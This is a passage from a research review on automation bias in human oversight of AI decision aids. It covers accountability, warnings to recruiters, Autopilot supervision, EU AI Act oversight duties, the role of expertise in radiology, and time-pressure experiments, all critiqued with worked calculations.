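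What people are accountable for probably matters a great deal. Checking the aid helps a student who must answer for accuracy, but it slows down a clerk who must answer for the number of cases closed each day. That clerk might check less than someone who is accountable for nothing.

The effect of accountability also depends on the audience. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and the audience is unknown to them. He points out that employees usually know their audience. An employee whose manager expects everyone to follow the aid can easily justify following it, even when it turns out to be wrong, but will find it harder to justify overruling it.

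A simple calculation shows how this can affect decisions. Let q be the probability, given all the evidence the user has seen, that the aid is wrong. Let A be the blame for following wrong advice and B the blame for overruling right advice. On a yes-or-no question, a user who wants to avoid blame should overrule the aid when:

q × A > (1 − q) × B

If wrongly following the aid and wrongly overruling it attract equal blame, a user who wants to minimize blame should overrule the aid when it is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly overruling it attracts four times as much blame, that user should follow it unless the chance that it is wrong exceeds 80%. Someone who has checked the evidence carefully and is 70% sure that the aid is wrong would then follow it anyway, so more accountability makes decisions worse in that situation.

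Wilkins's experiment suggests that accountability can change behaviour without improving the overall result. Forty people played a simulation game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. He told half of them that they would be interviewed afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in the separate scores of the player and the automated partner, but not in the combined score. They also did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, so it is unclear whether accountability caused the differences. The group told that no data was being collected may simply have played less seriously.

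### Warning recruiters about errors and about responsibility

Software that screens job applicants leaves the decision to the recruiter but supplies a ready-made answer. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested whether instructions could make people check such answers. Participants chose applicants using a dashboard that displayed an AI system's recommendations. One group received only general information about the system, another also learned that it could make errors, and a third learned that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers also varied how much the dashboard summarised the applicants' data.

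Participants who learned about possible errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly, but those who learned that they were responsible did not, which surprised the researchers. Wilkins's distinction may explain this. Telling people that a decision is theirs reminds them of an obligation, but it doesn't mean anyone will ask them to explain the decision. It also gives them no reason to think the recommendation might be wrong.

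The evidence that the warning led to better decisions is less direct. Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and careful people might do both without any warning. Participants who received the warning rated their own decisions more highly, but these ratings measure satisfaction, not decision quality.

Kupfer and colleagues recommend giving recruiters data that is less summarised. Participants with highly summarised data spent less time on the part of the dashboard that displayed it. They may have checked less, but a summary is also quicker to read. Whether recruiters choose better applicants with the detailed version matters more, and time spent on a screen is a poor measure of that.

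Together with Skitka's results, this experiment suggests that people benefit more from learning how an aid can fail than from hearing that the decision is theirs. Both experiments tested people soon after instructing them. A recruiter who is warned about errors once and then sees hundreds of good recommendations may well stop checking them.

### Drivers who monitor the car

A driver who uses Tesla's Autopilot has full authority, since they can take over at any moment. In the United States, they are also usually held accountable for a crash, and their own life is at stake. But while the system steers, the driver's main task is to monitor it. If authority and accountability were enough to make people monitor well, we would expect these drivers to do so.

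Kahn and colleagues describe how often drivers failed to supervise Autopilot. In the first fatal US crash involving the system, in 2016, it failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The US road-safety regulator later examined nearly a thousand crashes involving Autopilot. In its initial investigations, it found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver seemed to play a part, and concluded that the design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. These numbers don't show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall, because that depends on how many crashes the same drivers would have had without it.

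Kahn and colleagues attribute the problem largely to drivers who misunderstand what the system can do, and recommend qualification standards for users. But misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. One of their own examples is Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested the system shortly before the 2016 crash and reported missing exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". He added that he knew this was not a recommended use. His problem was attention, which a test of his knowledge would not have revealed.

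In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software update that made alerts more prominent and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers received no training with the update, and Kahn and colleagues report that drivers could ignore some of the safety features. The regulator opened an investigation into the update in April 2024. Suspending the feature seems more promising than making alerts more prominent, because suspension depends on what the driver does. An alert that drivers have learned to dismiss is much like Skitka's "Verify" prompt.

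### How organisations divide authority

Manufacturers and employers also decide how much authority people have over an aid. Airbus has traditionally designed its flight controls to keep pilots within certain limits, while Boeing has given pilots more power to override the automation. Kahn and colleagues conclude that each approach has its own risks and neither is necessarily best. They consider consistency more important, because pilots need to know in any situation whether they or the computer will prevail.

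A comparison of the rules around two US military air-defence systems describes the Army's use of the Patriot missile system as biased towards the system, and the Navy's use of the AEGIS combat system as biased towards the human. Both approaches led to harm. In the Patriot case, people followed wrong automated directions, and in the AEGIS case, people distrusted automation when they should have relied on it.

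These cases are a warning against assuming that human control is safe in itself. They can't show which policy is better, because the two services use different equipment in different conditions, and a case study of accidents leaves out the accidents that the same policy prevented.

### Human oversight under European law

European law relies heavily on human oversight. With some exceptions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by a computer alone if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Kupfer and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that merely approving the computer's output doesn't satisfy this rule, and that the person overseeing it has to actively assess it.

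The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring and border control. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

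These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

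The requirement to remain aware of automation bias has some experimental support, since the students who learned about it made fewer commission errors. But awareness did not reduce their omission errors, so an organisation that relied on it alone would leave its overseers poorly protected when a system fails to flag a case.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act lets EU or national law waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. Skitka's pairs did not test the two-person rule directly, because they shared a screen and only one of them could respond. Separate checks could work much better. If each checker misses 40% of false matches and they err independently, both will miss only 16%.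 But if the same misleading resemblance fools both, the figure could be close to 40%. The checkers are less likely to err independently if both see the system's answer before they look at the faces.

Neither article specifies how much time an overseer must have for each case. Suppose an official has to decide 60 cases in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes 20 minutes. The official can check at most 24 cases, which leaves no time for the other 36. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, it will make three errors a day. A random 24 cases will include 1.2 of those errors on average, and if a check exposes 60% of errors, the official will catch about 0.7. More than two errors a day will get through, even though the official has the legal power to reverse them all.

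The official also needs information that doesn't come from the system. A recruiter who sees only a score and a summary written by the same software can reject the recommendation, but has little basis for doing so. A recruiter who can also read the original application can check the recommendation against it, although this takes longer.

Authority to overrule the system is the easiest of these to grant on paper, but in practice it depends on what happens to people who use it. If overruling the system requires a written justification and agreeing with it takes one click, the organisation has made disagreeing harder than agreeing. A manager who asks about every reversal but never about an approval also discourages disagreement. Asking for reasons in a random sample of both reversals and approvals would reduce that imbalance.

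To test whether its overseers can do the job, an employer can add cases with known errors to their normal work, with a safeguard to stop wrong decisions from taking effect. It should count both the errors the overseers catch and the correct recommendations they reverse.

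## Expertise: who benefits from advice and who is misled

Some overseers will do better than others on a test like this, and expertise is the obvious explanation. But researchers use the word for at least three things: skill at the task, knowledge of the aid, and confidence in one's own judgement. Experienced professionals often have more of all three than novices, so comparing the two groups can't show which of the three made the difference.

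Skilled people are better at catching wrong advice because they can recognise the evidence against it. They also gain less from right advice, since they would often have found the answer anyway. Knowledge of the aid can raise or lower reliance. A doctor who knows that a program misses small fractures can look for those and accept its other findings, but one who knows only that it outperformed doctors in a trial may accept all its findings. Confidence makes people keep their own answer whether the advice is right or wrong, so it improves decisions only if it matches their skill. In signal detection terms, skill and detailed knowledge of the aid should raise sensitivity, while confidence only shifts the criterion towards rejecting advice.

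### Tutors and online volunteers

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Participants read tutors' written responses to a student who had just solved a maths problem, and judged whether each response was effective praise. Effective praise names what the student did well and credits effort instead of talent, so "good job" doesn't qualify. Two senior tutors had labelled the responses, and a learning scientist had settled their disagreements.

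All participants first completed a short course on effective praise, then judged 20 responses with each of five displays. One display had no AI. The others showed a label ("correct" or "incorrect") from a 2023 version of GPT-4, alone, with written reasoning, with highlighted passages, or with both. The model's age matters little here because the researchers chose the responses so that the label was right on 16 of every 20.

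| Display | Accuracy: tutors | Accuracy: volunteers | Errors when AI was right: tutors | Errors when AI was right: volunteers | Errors when AI was wrong: tutors | Errors when AI was wrong: volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | 71.4% | 25.1% | 22.3% | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Label only | 70.3% | 74.2% | 20.6% | 13.4% | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Label and reasoning | 72.6% | 74.8% | 15.6% | 11.5% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
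| Label and highlights | 70.7% | 76.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Label, reasoning and highlights | 72.9% | 76.8% | 16.0% | 8.3% | 71.8% | 83.9% |

(The "No AI" row gives errors on the same kinds of response when participants saw no label.)

Chen and colleagues call the errors in the last two columns overreliance. But people got about half of these responses wrong without the AI, so only the increase over the first row can be due to the advice.

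The volunteers were more accurate than the tutors overall (74.7% against 71.2%) because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right. Averaged over the four AI displays, their error rate was 7 percentage points lower than the tutors' when the AI was right and 10 points higher when it was wrong. At those rates, the volunteers would remain more accurate as long as the AI was wrong on less than about 42% of responses.

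The tutors' caution was of little value because they resisted good advice as well as bad. When the AI labelled a response correctly, its advice removed 28% of the errors that tutors made without it. When the AI labelled a response wrongly, its advice made tutors lose 37% of the answers they would have got right. For the volunteers, the figures were 52% and 56%. Neither group took good advice more readily than bad, so the tutors were less willing to accept advice but no better at judging when it was right.

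This is less surprising given that the tutors were no better at the task than the volunteers. Without the AI, they scored slightly lower, a difference that chance could easily explain. The study therefore can't show how people who are more skilled at a task respond to advice. The tutors may have been more confident because praising students is part of their job, but Chen and colleagues did not measure confidence. The groups also differed in age and sex. The tutors were 18 to 29 years old (average 22), and 64% were women. The volunteers were 23 to 73 (average 39), and 42% were women.

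It is also uncertain whether the volunteers gained more from the AI than the tutors did. The volunteers' accuracy rose by an average of 4.1 points and the tutors' by 2.0, but the difference between those gains was not statistically significant (p = 0.34).

Written reasoning made people follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong, while highlights had no significant effect on reliance. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. People took about 6 seconds per response with the label alone and 10 to 13 seconds with either kind of explanation.

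### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical studies usually compare groups that do differ in skill. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays. Each doctor received correct advice on six X-rays and incorrect advice on two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the doctors were told that it came from an AI system and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist.

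| Result on the two cases with wrong advice | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Both diagnoses right | 28% | 17% |
| One right | 44% | 41% |
| Both wrong | 28% | 42% |

These shares imply that radiologists diagnosed about 50% of the wrong-advice cases correctly and the other doctors about 38%. Accuracy was roughly 40 points higher in both groups when the advice was right, or about 90% for radiologists and 75% for the others. The radiologists' lead was about as large with right advice as with wrong advice, so their skill helped in both cases, with no sign that it especially helped them catch bad advice. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how many of the errors the advice caused.

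Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who got both cases wrong "susceptible" and conclude that individuals differ widely in susceptibility, but two cases per doctor are too few to support that conclusion. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of getting each case right, 25% would get both right and 25% would get both wrong, which is close to what happened.

The radiologists also rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. A hospital that surveyed them about the system might expect them to ignore its advice, when they would follow it about as much as a colleague's.

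Experience made more difference in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Inexperienced radiologists were about 80% accurate when the suggestion was right and 20% accurate when it was wrong. More experienced radiologists did about as well with right suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, with wrong suggestions, the moderately experienced were 25% accurate and the very experienced 46%. Experience therefore protected them partially, but even the most experienced lost more than a third of their accuracy when the suggestion was wrong.

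More recent studies mostly agree that wrong advice harms novices more:

- In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), the AI marked aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) that were not there. Inexperienced readers judged 19 of 30 scans unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers judged 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. The study had only nine readers, which suggests three in each experience group.
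- In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers, who also trusted the AI less.

The very experienced readers in the aneurysm study are an exception among professionals. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023) tested the same radiologists with and without AI on chest X-rays. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, the share of abnormalities the radiologists missed rose from 2.7% to between 21% and 33%, depending on how the experimenters presented the AI's result.

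### Which radiologists gain from AI?

Experience may not predict who benefits overall if novices suffer most from wrong advice but also gain most from right advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), a study of AI that looks for collapsed lungs, argues that both the gain and the risk are concentrated in junior doctors. But emergency specialists in the study improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases, so doctors who are senior in one field can still benefit from advice on a particular task.

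Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for ways to predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. They analysed 140 radiologists' estimates of the probability of various conditions on chest X-rays, made with and without AI. They measured error as the gap between a radiologist's estimate and the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the radiologist, AI changed this error by anything from a 1.3-point increase to a 1.4-point reduction, while unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

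Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who improved. When Yu and colleagues used all three to divide the radiologists into those likely to gain more and those likely to gain less, the two groups improved by an average of 0.07 and 0.09 points respectively. Each figure was uncertain by about 0.3 points either way, so the analysis could have missed a moderate difference. It also measured only the overall effect, and if experienced radiologists lose less from wrong advice but gain less from right advice, the two differences could cancel out.

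Skill without the AI did not reliably predict the gain from using it either, though a simpler analysis would have suggested that it did. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of X-rays without AI will probably do better on the next set even if the AI is useless, because the bad luck is unlikely to repeat. An analyst who subtracts one score from the other will credit the AI with the improvement. This effect, called regression to the mean, makes weak performers appear to benefit most.

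Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and the AI's effect on a separate set. When they used the same cases for both, each extra point of unaided error was associated with about 0.3 points of apparent benefit, and the relation was highly significant. With separate cases, it was no longer significant.

This problem doesn't discredit every finding that novices gain more. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a 2025 systematic review, found several studies in which less experienced readers benefited more from AI. Grouping readers by years of experience avoids the problem because luck doesn't affect which group a reader is in. However, many of the experience groups in that review had only one reader.

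Specialists may also gain less from advice because they have less room to improve. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) tested 117 internal and emergency medicine doctors and 106 radiologists, and the radiologists were already accurate on most cases. Harder X-rays might have shown a benefit for them too.

### Counting the same evidence twice

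In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) examined how radiologists combine an AI's prediction with their own evidence. Yu and colleagues had used data from the same project, so the two papers are not independent. The full experiment had 227 radiologists and used CheXpert, an academic program from 2019 that estimates the probability of disease from a chest X-ray. The reference answer was the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

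The program alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the program's but did not become more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the program was confident that disease was absent and reduced it when the program was uncertain. Access to the patient's clinical history, which the program lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

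To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled the radiologists' estimates as odds, meaning the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own evidence)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. An ideal radiologist gives full weight to the AI's evidence (b = 1) and to their own (d = 1), and counts only what the AI adds to what they already know. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists made two errors. They gave the AI too little weight, with b smaller than d, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

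For example, suppose a faint shadow leads a radiologist to put the probability of disease at 20%, or odds of 0.25. If the AI's prediction were independent evidence, it would multiply the odds by 4, but the AI is mostly responding to the same shadow, so the correct factor is 1.5. The correct final odds are 0.375, a probability of 27%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice but gives the AI only half weight (b = 0.5) will multiply the odds by the square root of 4, which is 2, and arrive at 33%, which is too far towards the AI's prediction even though the radiologist underweighted it.

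In this model, underweighting the AI's advice alone never makes a decision worse than it would have been without the AI, because the radiologist moves in the right direction but not far enough. Counting the same evidence twice can make the decision worse. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the underweighting but worsen the effect of double counting. In the example, giving the AI's advice full weight would move the estimate to 50%.

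General knowledge about the AI did not prevent these errors. The radiologists had read about its accuracy, seen 50 examples of its output, passed a comprehension test and been told in the instructions that it used only the X-ray. They probably needed to know something more specific, such as how much its prediction adds when they already suspect a disease. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless training can correct the errors, it is better to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

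### Does knowing about AI make people rely on it less?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries to study what people know about AI and how they respond to its advice. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then usually received a suggestion, right or wrong, from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, after which they could change their answer. An index of AI background combined a two-question quiz, how much participants had heard about AI, and their experience of programming and using AI applications.

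The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. In their view, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot use it appropriately.

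The curve shows how often people changed their answers, whether rightly or wrongly, so its peak isn't necessarily a peak in automation bias. The fall at the upper end is based on only the 25 participants who answered both quiz questions correctly. There is some evidence that knowledge improved decisions. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of consequential switches that went from wrong to right rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

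The survey also suggests that confidence matters apart from skill. Horowitz and Kahn used the score on five practice rounds, with feedback after each, as a proxy for confidence. People who got none right later switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, while those who got all five right switched 18% of the time. For many people, a high score was probably luck that made them more confident, rather than a sign of skill. Participants averaged 2.65 out of 5 on a task with two possible answers, barely better than guessing, and the spread of scores was close to what guessing would produce.

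The West Point cadets were compared with members of the public from this survey, who did the same task. The cadets scored 77% in practice, against 52% for the public, and knew more about AI. Yet neither difference seems to explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often. After adjusting for both, *What is Human in Judgment?* still estimates that cadets followed 8% of the wrong AI advice and the public 18%. Military training could explain the remaining gap, but so could the timing, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widespread.

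The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the aid had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing, while the matched public hardly distinguished between the two. Taking an aid's testing into account is closer to knowledge of that aid than general familiarity with AI is.

### From online volunteers to professionals

Much of the research on AI advice uses online volunteers because they are cheap and easy to recruit. Their results are most likely to apply to professionals when the task needs no special knowledge, because both groups can then see the evidence against wrong advice. Aircraft recognition with an on-screen guide nearly meets this condition, though cadets and the public still behaved differently. If only a specialist could spot the error, a volunteer who follows the advice may be making the best available choice, and the experiment can't show how a specialist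 would respond.

A researcher can check part of this by comparing how the two groups perform without the aid, but equally skilled groups can still respond differently to advice. The tutors and volunteers were about equally accurate on their own, yet their error rates differed by 10 points when the AI was wrong. The volunteers' results would therefore have been a misleading guide to how often tutors would accept advice.

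Comparisons between displays may carry over better from volunteers to tutors. Adding written reasoning to the label increased errors on wrong advice by 9 points among tutors and 4 among volunteers, and the display with both kinds of explanation had the highest average accuracy in both groups. A test on volunteers alone would have predicted that errors would increase among tutors, but not by how much. This is only one study, and the accuracy differences between the displays with explanations were small enough to be due to chance.

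Volunteers and professionals can also differ in their incentives and working conditions. A volunteer loses little by accepting a wrong answer, while a radiologist may have a patient to protect and a long queue of scans. Testing professionals online doesn't recreate their usual incentives, because the doctors in Gaube and colleagues' study also knew that no patient depended on their answers.

A developer could use volunteers to discard displays that people misread or ignore, then test the rest on professionals with their usual cases and workload. The second test should include some wrong advice and score decisions made with that advice separately.

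## Time pressure, workload and interruptions

A test of how well people decide with automated advice should include their usual workload, because people use advice differently when they are short of time. A short deadline makes the user's own judgement worse, so following a good aid helps more. It also makes the aid's advice harder to check, so users miss more of its errors.

Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, and the user follows it unless a check exposes an error. With plenty of time, the user would be right 80% of the time alone, and checks expose 60% of the aid's errors. With a short deadline, those figures drop to 60% and 20%. If the user never rejects right advice, the results are:

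| | Plenty of time | Short deadline |
|---|---|---|
| User alone | 80% right | 60% right |
| User with the aid | 96% right | 92% right |
| Aid's errors that get through, per 100 cases | 4 | 8 |
| Benefit of the aid | 16 points | 32 points |

The deadline doubles both the number of errors the user accepts and the benefit of having the aid. Relying more on the aid under pressure therefore doesn't necessarily make decisions worse, but it does if the aid is poor. With an aid that is right only 40% of the time, the hurried user would score 52%, which is worse than deciding alone.

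The example assumes that the aid is as accurate on urgent cases as on others. The aid may be less accurate in an emergency, when a scan is more likely to be blurred or a patient's record incomplete.

### Matching faces against the clock

Checking travellers against their passport photographs is a common task that allows little time for each decision. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested 129 people recruited online on a version of this task. Participants judged whether each of 78 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants then answered, saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system, and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right on 92.3% of pairs.

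| Viewing time | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 points |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 points |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 points |

(The figures before advice follow from averages in the paper.)

The system's advice improved accuracy significantly more when people had 2 seconds to view the material than when they had 10. With the shorter time, people were about 5 points less accurate before advice but only about 2 points less accurate afterwards, so the advice made up for more than half of the loss.

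The results look different when split by whether the system was right. The paper's counts of changed answers, combined with its other percentages, give these estimates for all viewing times together:

| | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| System right (72 pairs) | about 67% | about 83% |
| System wrong (6 pairs) | about 44% | about 27% |

On the six pairs where the system was wrong, people did worse than chance even before they saw its answer. The researchers had picked these pairs because they were the least clear-cut for a real face-recognition network, and they seem to have misled people too. People are poor at checking a system's answers if the cases that are difficult for the system are also difficult for them.

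On these estimates, participants gave up about 49% of their wrong answers when the system was right, and about 40% of their right answers when it was wrong. They could barely tell good advice from bad, because with the faces gone they had only their memory and their confidence to go on. The experiment therefore shows how people use advice they can't check, but not how a deadline interferes with checking.

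Participants' confidence wasn't a good guide either. When they said they were "definitely" right before seeing the advice, they were right 74% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the system. They would have done best to accept every answer it gave, but even at 2 seconds they relied on it too little.

Participants changed their answers more often under time pressure, on 17.7% of pairs at 2 seconds and 14.8% at 10 seconds, partly because they had more wrong answers to change. By a rough calculation, they disagreed with the system on 32% of pairs at 10 seconds and 36% at 2 seconds, and the share of those disagreements in which they accepted its answer rose from 46% to 50%. About half of the extra changes would therefore have happened even if participants had been no more willing to accept the system's answer.

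Hua and colleagues also predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors under pressure, but the difference was not statistically significant. After wrong advice, accuracy fell by 31% of its starting value with 10 seconds of viewing time, 45% with 5 seconds and 44% with 2 seconds. This roughly fits the prediction, but each participant saw only two wrong verdicts at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

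In an earlier version of the experiment, which used easier faces, the predicted effects were not significant, although the results pointed in the same direction. The researchers suspect that its participants were already too accurate to need much help, and they chose harder faces for the second attempt. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the result may apply only to tasks people find difficult.

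The experiment's deadlines also differ from those at a border. People in such experiments usually answer in five or six seconds when there is no limit, so the 10-second limit hardly constrained them. The deadlines also applied only to viewing, and participants could take as long as they liked to answer. Border officers are more likely to have a target time for the whole encounter (40 to 70 seconds per passenger, in figures that Hua and colleagues cite) while other passengers wait in a queue.

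### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

*Stuck on Suggestions* tested the effect of time limits on people who knew the task well and could still see the evidence when they saw the advice. Its 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. The working AI system was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

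Without the AI, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points with no time limit and 15.3 with the countdown. With the AI, the averages were 11.7 and 12.2. The AI seems to have helped more under time pressure, as the face-matching system did, but here the difference could easily be due to chance.

The experts' reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, a statistically significant difference. This score is the variant of the weight of advice that ignores whether the user moved toward or away from the advice. It is also weaker here because no group made both estimates without the AI. An expert who ignored the AI would probably still give a slightly different number two weeks later, and that difference would count as reliance. Since hurried estimates probably vary more, some of the increase may be noise.

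Negative consultations were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) in each condition. But the errors in those cases were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 points instead of 19.4. The researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but no more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is weak, because with so few cases and such varied errors, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in five.

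More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Across four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, the reliance score fell by about 0.06 with each band. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so the study provides little evidence about beginners. The analysis also combined estimates made with and without the countdown, so it doesn't show whether experience protects people from the effect of a deadline. Lower reliance doesn't necessarily mean better estimates, since the AI reduced errors on average.

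### When to show advice if time is short

Holding advice back until the user has answered takes time that a hurried user may not have. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested whether a deadline changes which design is better. In their main experiment, 316 people recruited online played doctors treating aliens. Each puzzle showed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules, which together gave players all the information they needed to choose a medicine.

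The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a suitable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. With half marks for the inferior medicine, it would have scored 70% on its own. Half of the participants saw two timers, one for the whole 20-minute session and one for the recommended maximum of 60 seconds per puzzle. The second timer turned red when the 60 seconds were up, but participants could continue.

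| | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers | Poor advice followed, no timers | Poor advice followed, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| AI second | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

("Poor advice" includes the inferior medicines.)

When the AI's advice was there from the start, the timers made people follow much more of its poor advice. Their score fell by only 3 points, so that increase alone overstates how much worse their decisions got. The score of people without the AI fell by 15 points, so the benefit of having the AI roughly doubled, from 11 points to 23, much as in the worked example. The size of that increase in benefit is uncertain, because only about 20 people worked without the AI in each condition.

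Without timers, it made little difference whether the advice came first or second. With timers, the scores were still similar, but people took 14 seconds less per puzzle when they saw the advice first. At those speeds, a player would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 22, and earn about 22 points instead of 17. They would also lose about 8 points to poor prescriptions instead of 5. The faster design is better if a patient who goes untreated is as badly off as one who gets the wrong medicine. If a wrong medicine does much more harm than a delay, the slower design may be better.

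The best design may also depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who followed a lot of poor advice and those who followed little, and found that people's behaviour in the first half of the session predicted how they behaved in the second. Among people who worked under the timers with a random mixture of designs, the heavy followers scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when it came second. The others did about as well either way, and were faster when it came first. On easy puzzles, the heavy followers did no worse when the advice came first.

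This suggests saving late advice for hard cases and for people who tend to follow whatever they see. The researchers call the comparison exploratory, and each group had only about 23 people. Personality questionnaires did not reliably identify the heavy followers, so a system would have to identify them from cases where the right answer later becomes known. Mixing designs can also change how people behave. Without timers, people who saw early advice on only some puzzles followed more of its errors than people who saw it on every puzzle.

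In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. The timers did not significantly increase reliance on poor advice, apparently because people who had worked under pressure kept working the same way after the timers disappeared. If that happens at work, the effects of a busy hour could last into a quiet one. Experiments in which the same people work with and without a deadline, as in the face-matching and pathology experiments, may also understate the deadline's effect.

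### Why findings on time pressure conflict

Other research is divided on whether people rely more on an aid under pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2008 experiment by Rice and colleagues in which people relied on it more, and 2022 work by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on it less. Hua and colleagues describe an experiment on searching medical X-rays in which hurried participants with an aid searched less of the image. They interpret this as greater reliance on the aid.

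These descriptions may concern different experiments, but they also show that "reliance" can mean either searching less of an image or following more of the aid's advice. Someone with half the time has to search less whatever they think of the aid, and may then reject its answer. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, used a method that separates the two. Participants had 5 or 10 seconds to inspect an X-ray of a bag and had to uncover it piece by piece with the mouse, so the researchers could record both how much each participant saw and what they decided.

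The experiments also shortened different parts of the decision:

| Experiment | What the deadline shortened | Evidence still visible with the advice? | Change in reliance under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Looking at the faces | No | Changed answers rose from 14.8% to 17.7% of pairs |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | The whole estimate | Yes | Score rose from 0.48 to 0.54 |
| Swaroop and colleagues, AI first | The whole puzzle | Yes | Poor advice followed rose from 41% to 59% |
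| Swaroop and colleagues, AI second | The first answer and the revision | Yes | Poor advice followed rose from 36% to 44%, possibly by chance |

In work by Cao and colleagues, which Swaroop and colleagues summarise, participants always answered before seeing the AI's advice. Giving them less time to form a first answer had no consistent effect on their reliance on the AI, but giving them less time to revise that answer usually made them rely on the AI less.

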